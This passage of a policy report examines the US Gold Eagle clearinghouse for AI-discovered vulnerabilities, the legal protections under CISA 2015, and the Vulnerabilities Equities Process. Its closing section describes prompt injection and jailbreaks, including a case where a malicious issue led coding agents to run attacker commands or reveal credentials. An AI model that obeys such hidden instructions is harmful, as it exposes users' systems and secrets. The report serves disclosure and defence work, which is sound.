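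CISA's August documents on Gold Eagle predate the change and refer to VINCE. CISA now runs all its own casework on VINCE-NT, so the Gold Eagle reports it takes on presumably go there, but the agency does not appear to have confirmed this.

### One flaw's path through the clearinghouse

Suppose a regional bank and a water utility both take part in Gold Eagle. The bank uses an AI model to scan the free software it depends on, and the model finds the flaw from the earlier example in how the image library handles malformed pictures. That same week, a contractor for the utility finds the same flaw with a different model.

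In the table below, "documented" means that an official publication describes the step. "Stated" means that the only basis is what officials told journalists.

| Step | Basis | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Documented | Who may send reports in bulk |
| Removal of duplicates | Documented as a function | How the software matches reports |
| Validation | Documented as a function | Whether a person confirms each flaw |
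| Ranking | Goal documented, team stated | The criteria |
| Hand-over | Documented | Whether cases now open in VINCE or VINCE-NT |
| Repair | Goal documented, engineers stated | Who the engineers are |
| Distribution | Goal documented, system stated | Who gets a warning before a patch exists |

The bank can report the flaw directly to the library's maintainer, as finders usually do, or to CERT/CC or CISA. Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes CISA's advice to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure, so Gold Eagle is for reports that AI tools produce in volume. No public document defines the boundary, so a single flaw found by a model could plausibly go through either VINCE or Gold Eagle.

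The public form on the CERT/CC site helps explain why the government wanted another channel. It asks for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions for an attack, and the tools the finder used, and it accepts one file of up to 10 megabytes. A finder can report several flaws on one form only if they affect the same product. This works well for a researcher with one bug, but a company with hundreds of findings across many products would need at least one form for each product.

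Next, Gold Eagle is supposed to remove duplicates, using the sort of checks CISA already relies on but at a much larger scale. Idaho National Laboratory handles disclosure cases for CISA, and its team leader explained the routine in May. Staff check for an existing CVE record, search old cases and publications, then catalogue the finding and open a case (Bean, 2026, *Insights into the CVD Process*).

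Matching the bank's report with the contractor's may be hard. The bank's malformed picture could crash one part of the library and the contractor's another, even if both crashes come from the same missing check on image size. Software that compares only the crashes would treat one flaw as two. Merging two separate flaws is a worse mistake, because the maintainer might fix one and close both reports. CISA has not published Gold Eagle's method or its error rate. No method can catch a duplicate that was reported privately to the maintainer unless the maintainer shares it.

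CISA also lists validation among Gold Eagle's functions, and SEI plans to use AI to analyse the reports. It is unclear whether a person then reproduces each flaw. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated" because companies now use the models better. Anthropic's scanning partly supports his view, since reviewers judged about nine in ten of the flaws they checked to be real. But participants in July's CVE forum were still receiving reports with fabricated evidence, and a clearinghouse may get submissions from people less careful than Anthropic's reviewers.

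The unnamed official told CNN that industry and government engineers then rank the flaws, but the criteria aren't public. CISA's June directive on patching would be an obvious starting point for them, though the government does not appear to have said that Gold Eagle uses it. The image library would presumably rank high anyway, because so many products contain it.

Once the report is handed over, it becomes a case, and the process from then on is much better documented. Coordinators bring in the maintainer and the twenty product makers. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* explains that each vendor marks itself as affected, unaffected or unknown and can add an official statement. By default, only the coordinators see these answers until publication, but a vendor can choose to share them with everyone in the case. A printer company can therefore tell the coordinators that its products are vulnerable without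 telling its competitors.

There is less evidence about how flaws are repaired. In ordinary disclosure the vendor writes the patch, and CISA describes its own part as working with vendors to develop and release one. The official on the July call said that the team of engineers would also "fix those vulnerabilities". It is not known who employs these engineers or how many there are. In an open-source project, they could save the maintainer a lot of work by writing a patch, which the maintainer could accept or reject. They couldn't do this for the printer company, whose code only its own staff can change, and they could do little for most of the twenty product makers.

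The official told The Record that, at launch, administrators were still creating a way to send flaws to the right organisations without leaks. Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure as recipients of validated findings. An operator that learns of the flaw before a patch exists can block image files or take a machine offline. But every operator that gets an early warning could leak it, and there are far more water utilities and banks than image-library maintainers. The government has not explained how it makes that trade-off.

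CISA normally gives affected users time to apply a fix before it publishes an advisory and a CVE record. Gold Eagle might follow the same order.

### Coordinating scans and ranking patches

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinating scans works only for "the people inside the tent". Researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers. She is right, and a voluntary American programme has no obvious way to prevent this. She does think the programme could stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans, and that participants might waste less computing power.

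The saving from avoiding duplicate scans may also be smaller than it looks, because two scans of the same code do not always find the same flaws. The curl developers had already run several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one more genuine vulnerability. If Gold Eagle told a second team to scan something else, the team would save money but might leave a flaw unfound. The case for coordination is strongest when two teams plan to run the same model in much the same way.

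Moussouris makes a similar complaint about ranking in her post for Luta Security. She argues that two or possibly three of the four criteria in CISA's directive depend on the organisation, so no central body can set one order for installing patches that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. This is a good argument against a single national list of what to install first, but a weaker one against a ranking for maintainers. A maintainer of the image library with forty reports waiting needs to know which flaw would do the most damage across all the library's users, and a body that hears from many users is well placed to estimate that.

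The government may also know things that a maintainer cannot, such as which industries foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs are targeting. Cybersecurity Dive gives this as a reason the clearinghouse could help developers choose which flaws to patch first. The agencies would have to turn secret intelligence into advice that a volunteer without a security clearance can read, and they have not said whether they will.

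### Whether CERT/CC has enough analysts

Moussouris also told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait for weeks or months. The backlog would probably appear first in VINCE. According to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*, a new report stays in a "Pending" state while coordinators decide whether to accept it.

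Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic alone sent about 3,500 reports to open-source maintainers, or around 21 a day. If one coordinating body had to handle them all, and each took an analyst half a day, it would need roughly 15 full-time analysts. This estimate covers only one company's reports, and the half-day is a guess. A case with twenty vendors would take far longer.

SEI's answer is to have AI analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC's staff. This should help with sorting, but less with the slow part of coordination, which is persuading twenty companies to agree on a date. VINCE-NT may also reduce CERT/CC's workload by moving CISA's cases to CISA, but CISA has staffing troubles of its own. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted an industry source saying that personnel cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at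 CISA to share information with.

Lorenc doubts that Gold Eagle will be flooded with reports. He expects most people to keep reporting to vendors and maintainers first and to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination. CERT/CC might then be able to handle the reports, but the clearinghouse would receive only a small fraction of the flaws that AI finds. Moussouris wants the government to accept that one organisation can handle far fewer flaws than exist across all critical software, and to add capacity deliberately.

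### A store of unpatched flaws

A database of serious, unfixed flaws would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service or a ransomware gang. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot" because thieves could take from one place what they would otherwise have to steal from a thousand organisations.

vuln.today's *Vince* lists seven numbered flaws in the VINCE software. One from 2026 lets outsiders create or update tickets by forging an email's sender, and another exposed user information to anyone with a login. Both are rated medium severity. Luta Security cites a case in which CISA's access keys for Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. In November, a Treasury bureau that fights financial crime took systems offline after a hack, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). No link between that attack and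 Gold Eagle has been reported, but the Treasury is in charge of the clearinghouse.

This kind of risk existed before Gold Eagle, though. VINCE already held reports of unpatched flaws, as do large software companies and Anthropic. How much Gold Eagle adds to the risk depends on how many flaws it collects that nobody else has, and how long they stay unpatched. A stolen report loses most of its value once people have installed the fix, so thieves would find little worth taking if the clearinghouse gets flaws fixed in days. But if it collects them faster than maintainers can patch them, as has happened with Anthropic's reports, the number of unpatched flaws in its files will grow every month.

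Moussouris recommends strict limits on who can see what, and a plan for responding to a breach. The official on the July call said that administrators wanted to share flaws without leaks. The public knows little else about Gold Eagle's security. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the agencies could still publish an outside audit or tell participants how quickly they would learn of a breach.

### Why the Treasury is in charge

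The choice of the Treasury surprised many specialists. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades. The Treasury, she said, "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which secures code written with AI, pointed out that Congress gave the job to CISA before the administration cut the agency back. He favors restaffing CISA and rebuilding its partnerships.

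The arrangement makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview, and the Treasury is their usual contact in government. The Treasury is also less involved in the daily work than its title suggests. In the documented parts of the process, someone who finds a flaw deals with CISA or CERT/CC, which have the relationships that Moussouris describes. The Treasury's lack of those relationships will matter more when someone has to decide which industries get help first, or ask a hostile vendor to hurry.

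Stamos's alternative may well be better, but an agency cannot rehire experienced staff in the thirty days the order gave the government to form the clearinghouse. Two of Axios's sources said CISA had already taken a secondary role in the response to Mythos by May. Returning to the older system may become harder the longer another department does CISA's job.

### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Private companies and foundations set up three coordination projects of their own at about the same time. Luta Security distinguishes them by what they do:

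- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates disclosure.
- Athena, from Chainguard, organises findings.
- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes.

Gold Eagle overlaps with all of them. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that he did not see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into the existing structures. Stamos said the private sector was already "doing a great job". CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private work and does not replace it.

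The overlap could recreate the problem Gold Eagle is supposed to solve. Suppose the bank reports the image flaw to Gold Eagle and the contractor reports it to Akrites. Each body checks its own reports for duplicates, finds none, and sends the maintainer a report. With four such bodies, the maintainer could get four reports of the same flaw, each marked as validated. To prevent this, the bodies would have to compare their lists before contacting anyone, which means showing each other unpatched flaws. No agreement to do so appears to be public.

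Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the hubs will work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". That seems achievable, since CERT/CC has long worked with vendors that run their own programmes. But the flowchart would need to be ready before the reports arrive, and the hubs started within weeks of each other.

Private hubs may also leave some operators without help, a limit Stamos doesn't mention when praising them. A company that sells fixes has good reason to serve its customers first, and a foundation for open-source software may have little to offer an operator whose problem is in a commercial control system. A public body can at least try to fill both gaps.

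### Warnings for those who run infrastructure

Critics are most positive about Gold Eagle's potential to tell people how to respond to a discovered flaw. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that explaining a vulnerability and the action to take is "a really important role for the government". For example, a water plant may run a controller that staff can't update without stopping the pumps. They need to know whether they can disconnect it from the internet or block the kind of traffic that carries the attack, which they can't learn from a CVE number alone.

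This is more useful when an attack comes before the patch, because an operator can then only use a workaround, and somebody has to send it the instructions. In March the security firm Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to the same article. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that local governments and other small operators could gain most, because they lack the staff to find and assess flaws themselves. WaterISAC's participation gives at least the water sector a way to pass on such advice.

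The clearinghouse could also help people who depend on software versions that the developers have abandoned. These users sometimes write their own patches, but others with the same problem never hear of them. Gold Eagle could check and publicise these patches. This would take few resources compared with finding new flaws, and it wouldn't need the vendor's cooperation.

The 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, shows where national coordination matters. CNN says it exposed hundreds of millions of devices to attack. Government and industry then spent months tracking down the affected products, according to CyberScoop, partly because few companies record which open-source code their products contain. A clearinghouse that already had working contacts with vendors and operators could shorten that search considerably, even if it handled only a few flaws a year. Despite her objections, Moussouris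 thinks a body that checks findings and routes fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well".

Gold Eagle depends on companies reporting the flaws they find. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief who now works at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government has given few details about the protection companies would get, and that companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that a bank that reports its flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

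## What protects companies that share flaws, and what the government may do with them

When a bank reports its flaws to Gold Eagle, its main protection against lawsuits and regulators is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This law lets companies share technical information about cyber threats with the government and each other, even where another law would forbid it. People in Washington usually call it "CISA 2015", so they regularly confuse it with CISA, the agency Congress created in 2018.

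The 2015 information-sharing law does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out. It predates the Gold Eagle clearinghouse by more than ten years. A participating company therefore gets protection only if its reports fit the law's older definitions, and Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to check this with their lawyers.

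### Whether the law covers flaws, proofs of concept and patches

The law covers two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes hostile scanning of a network, methods of exploiting a vulnerability, and the damage from an attack. The list also includes security vulnerabilities, which the law defines broadly as any feature of equipment, code or working methods that "could" help someone get past a security control.

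The definition covers unexploited flaws because it includes the word "could". The Departments of Homeland Security (DHS) and Justice (DOJ) read it the same way in their *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), whose examples include a software publisher that shares a flaw it has discovered in its own product. The guidance does not have the force of law, but a company that followed it would have a good argument in court.

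A proof of concept shows a method of exploitation, which is also on the list. The guidance even allows a manufacturer to share malware found on its network, which is much more dangerous than a picture that makes an image library malfunction. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary" to identify the flaw. If a proof of concept also steals passwords and hides from antivirus software, that extra code might fall outside the law.

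A patch fits better under "defensive measure", which means something applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. A workaround, such as a firewall rule that blocks malformed pictures, also fits better there. The definition excludes anything that gives unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harms it. A company can offer its patch to others, but it needs their written consent to install it on their machines.

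Wiley lists deploying defensive measures among the activities protected from liability, but the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) names only monitoring, sharing and receiving. If a contractor installs a patch from Gold Eagle at a hospital and it breaks the scanners, the contractor has no clear protection under this section.

The law doesn't clearly protect false alarms. The definition includes unusual activity that "appears to indicate" a vulnerability, but that fits events on a network better than a model's mistaken claim about source code. A company that sends Gold Eagle hundreds of unchecked findings will probably include some false alarms, and a vendor may have a stronger grievance about a false report than a true one.

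### Protections and conditions

If a report qualifies, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving it. Competitors are also exempt from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or help each other deal with a threat. So two rival printer companies could work together on a fix for the image library, as long as they don't use their meetings to discuss prices or customer lists.

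The U.S. Code also restricts how the government handles a report. Agencies must withhold it from anyone who requests it under public-records laws. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through an enforcement action, although regulators may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules. A trade secret keeps its legal protection when a company shares it with the government.

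To get these protections, a company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and guard it against unauthorised access. It must also remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. For example, a bank that uses a customer's scanned cheque as a proof of concept would have to remove the customer's name and account number. If it knowingly left them in, it would lose all the law's protections for that report.

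A company that reports to the federal government is protected from lawsuits only if it uses an approved channel, a further condition that could cause trouble for Gold Eagle. DHS and DOJ list CISA's web forms, email and automated feed as approved channels. A company can also report a cybersecurity threat to its own federal regulator, or discuss an indicator with another agency after sharing it properly. A company that reports to an agency in any other way loses its protection from lawsuits but keeps the other protections, even if the agency forwards the report to DHS immediately.

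The Treasury, which manages Gold Eagle, isn't on that list. A company that reports a flaw directly to the Treasury would therefore lack liability protection unless the Treasury office involved is its regulator. A report submitted through a CISA portal should be protected. The president could name the Treasury as a second official channel by giving Congress 30 days' notice, but does not appear to have done so. The law forbids the president from choosing the Defense Department (now the Department of War) or the NSA for this role.

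A company that reports a flaw to another private organisation, such as CERT/CC or an industry group like WaterISAC, gets liability protection for sharing it. The company keeps that protection even if the industry group later passes the information to the government improperly. Public bodies generally don't get liability protection, but city water and power utilities do, because the law treats them as private entities.

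### Lapses and short extensions

Congress originally set the law to expire on 30 September 2025 and did not renew it in time. It was out of force throughout that autumn's government shutdown, which ended on 12 November. Fein's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explained that Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026. The next extension ran to 30 September 2026 and changed only the date, according to Covington's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

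In early September 2026 both chambers passed a stopgap funding bill that moved the expiry date to 11 December, and sent it to the president (The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). The bill became law, and on 2 November DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that it was keeping the protections in place.

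On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The law will expire on 11 December unless Congress enacts this bill or another that extends it.

Long-term renewal of the information-sharing law has wide support. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for it, and a coalition of 35 industry groups is pressing for it (DiMolfetta 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The groups want a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). In 2025, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to extend the law to 2035.

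The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes. The amendment has little to do with software flaws. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, whose past work on online misinformation had angered Paul. Two of the renewal bills would rename the law.

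Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to lead the committee. Hassan co-sponsored one of the ten-year renewal bills, so the law's prospects should improve if it stays in force through the winter.

The Congressional Research Service warned that without the law the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call in October that the lack of a long-term renewal had not led to "too much change" in sharing. However, he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That would hurt Gold Eagle more than an established group like the Alliance, because Gold Eagle still has to recruit most of its participants.

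### A bank's report before and after a lapse

Suppose a bank's AI model finds a flaw in the software the bank uses to read scanned cheques. The flaw lets anyone who submits a malformed cheque image run commands on the bank's server. On 9 December the bank reports the flaw through VINCE-NT, CISA's disclosure portal. It attaches an invented cheque that triggers the flaw and a filter rule that blocks such images.

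The report describes a vulnerability, contains no customer data and goes through a CISA web form, so it should get every protection in the law. Those protections also survive a lapse in the law two days later, because a provision after *Construction and preemption* in the U.S. Code keeps the law in effect for anything companies shared before it expired.

The vendor's licence could still cause a problem if it forbids customers to reveal the results of security tests. The law requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing, but it also does not override contracts. If the vendor sued for breach of contract, each side could cite a provision in its favour. It is unclear which would win, so the bank's lawyers should read the licence before the bank shares the flaw.

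Now suppose that Congress lets the law lapse and the bank sends the same report on 14 December.

| Event | Report on 9 December | Report on 14 December, after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sues over the disclosure | Court should dismiss, unless the licence prevails | Bank relies on ordinary legal defences |
| A journalist requests the report | Agency must withhold it | Agency needs another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets |
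| The bank's regulator reads it | No use in an enforcement action over lawful activity | This law sets no limit |
| The bank warns a rival bank | Antitrust exemption | No exemption, but a lawsuit is unlikely |
| An agency wants to use the flaw | Only for purposes listed in the law | This law sets no limit |

The antitrust risk is small because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014, before the law existed, that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break antitrust rules. A vendor would also look bad if it sued a customer for privately reporting a dangerous flaw.

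After the first lapse, Wiley's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* warned of lawsuits under wiretapping and privacy laws. Those laws matter more to companies that monitor network traffic, which contains people's communications, than to a bank that reports a fault in code. For the bank, losing the limits on regulators and on public release is more serious, because a report of an open hole in its server could embarrass it before regulators or the public.

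Even while the law is in force, the bank's regulator can learn about the flaw independently through its usual examinations. If attackers had already used the flaw, the bank would also have to file any incident report that other rules require, even if it had voluntarily reported the flaw to CISA.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The last row of the table concerns the risk that the government will keep a flaw secret and use it. NSA collects foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computers, and it can do so through flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. The government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it for intelligence, military or police work. The procedure dates from about 2010, and the White House published a charter for it in November 2017.

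Under the charter, an agency that discovers a flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They then have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with the recommendation. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, it goes to a board whose members include the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense and the CIA. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

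The agencies are supposed to weigh a flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against how many people use the affected product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much harm it could do. They can also choose something between secrecy and full disclosure, such as telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. Every year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

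The charter treats disclosure as the right choice in most cases. Supporters of the process argue that some targets, such as a foreign weapons programme, are hard to reach any other way, and that a flaw few people could find is relatively safe to keep. But a government can't guarantee that a flaw will stay secret. The NSA kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until someone stole its exploit, which became public in 2017. Criminals and foreign governments used it soon afterwards, most famously in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

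Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agencies balance these risks. An unclassified report to Congress listed 39 flaws as disclosed through the process in 2023 but omitted the number withheld. A board that debates flaws one by one could not handle even a small part of the thousands that AI models now find.

### Whether agencies could keep a flaw from Gold Eagle

No published rule appears to explain how the process applies to clearinghouse reports. Executive Order 14409 does not address it. The charter covers only newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and a flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. If the bank tells the vendor before it tells Gold Eagle, the flaw falls outside the process and loses much of its value for spying.

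The risk is greater if the bank tells only Gold Eagle, because some time will pass before coordinators contact the vendor, and the flaw may still meet the charter's conditions during that time. It is unclear whether a company's report counts as a discovery by the government. If it does not, the agencies might not have to submit the flaw for review.

The 2015 information-sharing law offers a stronger safeguard while it is in force, because it lets agencies use a company's report only for purposes listed in the U.S. Code. The broadest is a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information, so it would not cover breaking into a foreign ministry's computers to read its email.

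Other, less reassuring purposes on the list include preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and investigating computer crime, espionage and theft of trade secrets. An agency that wanted to use the cheque flaw against a ransomware gang could argue that it was serving one of these purposes. The civil-liberties group CDT criticised the list early on for letting agencies use cybersecurity information for purposes other than cybersecurity.

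The law also provides that it does not "affect the conduct of authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". The more natural reading is that this preserves powers the agencies already had, without cancelling the specific ban on unlisted uses, but a government lawyer might read it as permission to use any flaw that reaches an intelligence agency. Even on the more natural reading, nothing stops NSA from using a flaw it found independently, and a company would have no way to check a claim of independent discovery.

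NSA could see Gold Eagle reports even if it plays no part in running the clearinghouse. The law requires DHS to pass indicators automatically to several departments, including Defense, which contains NSA, and to the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. DHS must also send them any indicators that arrive outside the real-time system as quickly as is practical. The legal status that protects the bank from lawsuits therefore also requires DHS to share the bank's report across the government. If officials applied this rule literally to unpatched flaws, leaks would be more likely.

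A participation agreement could close much of this gap by requiring Gold Eagle to tell the vendor within a few days and forbidding any intelligence use in the meantime. Under the charter, agreements with private partners can limit the government's choices, and Wiley suggests contract terms as a fallback if the 2015 law lapses. The government does not appear to have published Gold Eagle's terms. Until it does, a cautious company can report the flaw to the vendor first.

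### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

Two sets of discoveries about encryption tested how developers and governments handle weaknesses that no single vendor can patch. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

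At least one outside group, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, probably saw the attack early. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* is also dated November. The panel found that the attack did not break the two main US standards, though it expected the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December NIST, which publishes them, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It is less clear when NIST and NSA first learned of the attack.

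That same week, US officials urged organisations to replace their current encryption faster because of other, still-unpublished discoveries. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries concerned encryption already in use and were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

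Gold Eagle had no known part in either case. Its process relies on someone being able to write a patch, but replacing an encryption method means changing software and equipment in thousands of organisations. That can take years, so a 90-day embargo would make little difference. The 2015 law might still protect a company that reported a weakness in an encryption method, because the law's definition of a vulnerability includes a flaw in a "process, or procedure".

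The officials' warning resembles the charter's middle option, in which the government gives people defensive advice without revealing the flaw. There is no public evidence that they used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to choose that option. The choice is especially hard for NSA, which helps protect the government's own encrypted communications and tries to read those of other countries. The warning gave defenders a reason to act quickly and gave attackers little information they could use, but officials did not disclose whether any agency was using the discoveries in the meantime.

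## Reporting flaws in AI systems themselves

Many weaknesses in AI models are like a weak encryption method in that no single company can remove them with a patch. The email assistant described earlier, which obeys instructions hidden in a web page, is vulnerable to an attack called prompt injection. In a related attack, called a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. Anyone who discovers either problem can report it as a flaw in an AI system, but the usual process for software flaws helps much less with it.

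### Why AI-system flaws fit ordinary disclosure badly

A software maintainer confirms a flaw by reproducing it. The malformed picture from the earlier example makes the image library malfunction every time or nearly every time, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a hidden instruction can work on one attempt and fail on the next. If it works 3% of the time, an attacker who tries it on 1,000 users would succeed about 30 times, yet a developer who tries it ten times has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might reasonably close the report as a false alarm.

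A useful report therefore needs a success rate as well as an example. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON 32 in which participants had to submit statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes about them.

Most popular models also run on the developer's own servers, where outsiders often can't see when the developer changes something. If an attack stops working, the researcher may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or the last few attempts failed by chance. The developer needs to know which version the researcher used and how. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and is also available through other companies' products. On most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, the researcher identifies the model only by name or gives the details in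 a free-text box.

The same weakness can appear in many companies' products, either because they use the same model or because different developers' models are vulnerable to the same attack. Correcting a faulty software library provides a fix for every product that uses it, but rival AI models share no such component, so each developer needs its own fix. Developers rarely seem to pass reports on to competitors, so whoever found the flaw has to notify each one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

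These flaws are also harder to repair, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The email assistant's maker could quickly add a filter, or stop the assistant from sending files without the user's approval. Making the model itself less likely to act on hidden text may require retraining, which can change other behaviour, so the model has to be tested again. Even then, the attack might still work, only less often. This makes it hard to choose when to publish the flaw, because ordinary disclosure is planned around an eventual fix.

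Finally, security flaws can be hard to separate from safety failures. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability by reference to a security policy. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw similarly but extend the policy to cover safety and "other undesirable effects". Their definition could include a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions, even without an attacker. Researchers they consulted noted that such behaviour can seem minor for one user but be severe across a society. Software severity scores weren't designed to measure this kind of harm.

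Companies often send security and safety reports to different teams, so a researcher has to guess whether a flaw counts as a security or a safety problem. Google, for example, divides prompt attacks into four categories. Its vulnerability programme accepts three of them, and content violations go through separate channels.

### Which AI flaws get CVE numbers

A coding error in AI software can get a CVE number like any other software vulnerability. Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents, had an error (CVE-2025-3248) that let people run their own code on a Langflow server without logging in. According to Fortune (2025), the security firm CrowdStrike saw several attackers exploit it to obtain credentials and install malware. Users could fix the error by installing a newer version.

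A model's susceptibility to hidden instructions often gets no CVE number. A CVE record normally identifies a product and its affected versions, which are hard to specify when the weakness is a tendency in a model that the developer can change at any time. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE records related to machine learning, from 2020 and 2023.

That count must rest on a narrow definition, because AI products have received many more. BeyondMachines reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk found over 30 vulnerabilities in more than ten AI coding tools during a six-month investigation, and that 24 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers. Marzouk's attacks exploited how the AI tools interact with the code editors they are built into. The makers could therefore change the product around the model, and users could learn from a CVE record which version contained the change.

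Vendors issue many of the CVE numbers for their own products, so a developer may get to decide whether its model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Developers disagree about which behaviours count. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security.

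Model extraction, which means copying a model by sending it many queries, was in scope in 90% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection. These percentages presumably cover only the policies that mention such attacks, since so few vendors address AI security. The difference isn't surprising, since model extraction threatens the vendor's own property, while prompt injection mostly harms its customers.

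### Three coding agents and one malicious message

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports a 2026 case in which researchers found the same kind of critical flaw in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents can read and respond to "issues", the messages people post on a software project's page to report bugs or ask for features. Anyone can post an issue on a public project. A single malicious issue could lead an agent to run an attacker's commands or reveal credentials, which the attacker might then use to tamper with the project's software.

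All three companies released mitigations. Anthropic issued several patches for its agent, Claude Code, and the flaw received the number CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code is a program with numbered versions that customers install, so the CVE system could handle this flaw much as it would one in a web browser.

The patches probably did not make the underlying models immune to hidden instructions. eSecurity Planet warned that organisations with similar default settings might still be at risk, and recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible, isolating them from other systems and monitoring them continuously. These measures limit the damage after a model has followed hidden instructions. Customers have to apply them themselves, and no one can tell from a CVE record whether they have.

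### The 2025 playbook and the proposed information-sharing centre

The federal government was working on flaws in AI systems well before it announced Gold Eagle. In January 2025, after two tabletop exercises in 2024, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership for planning cyber defence with companies and other governments. The playbook provides checklists for companies that build or use AI to report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems to CISA, and it explains what the agency can do with the information. Participation is voluntary. The playbook is more useful to companies that already have a relationship with CISA than to independent researchers who have found a jailbreak.

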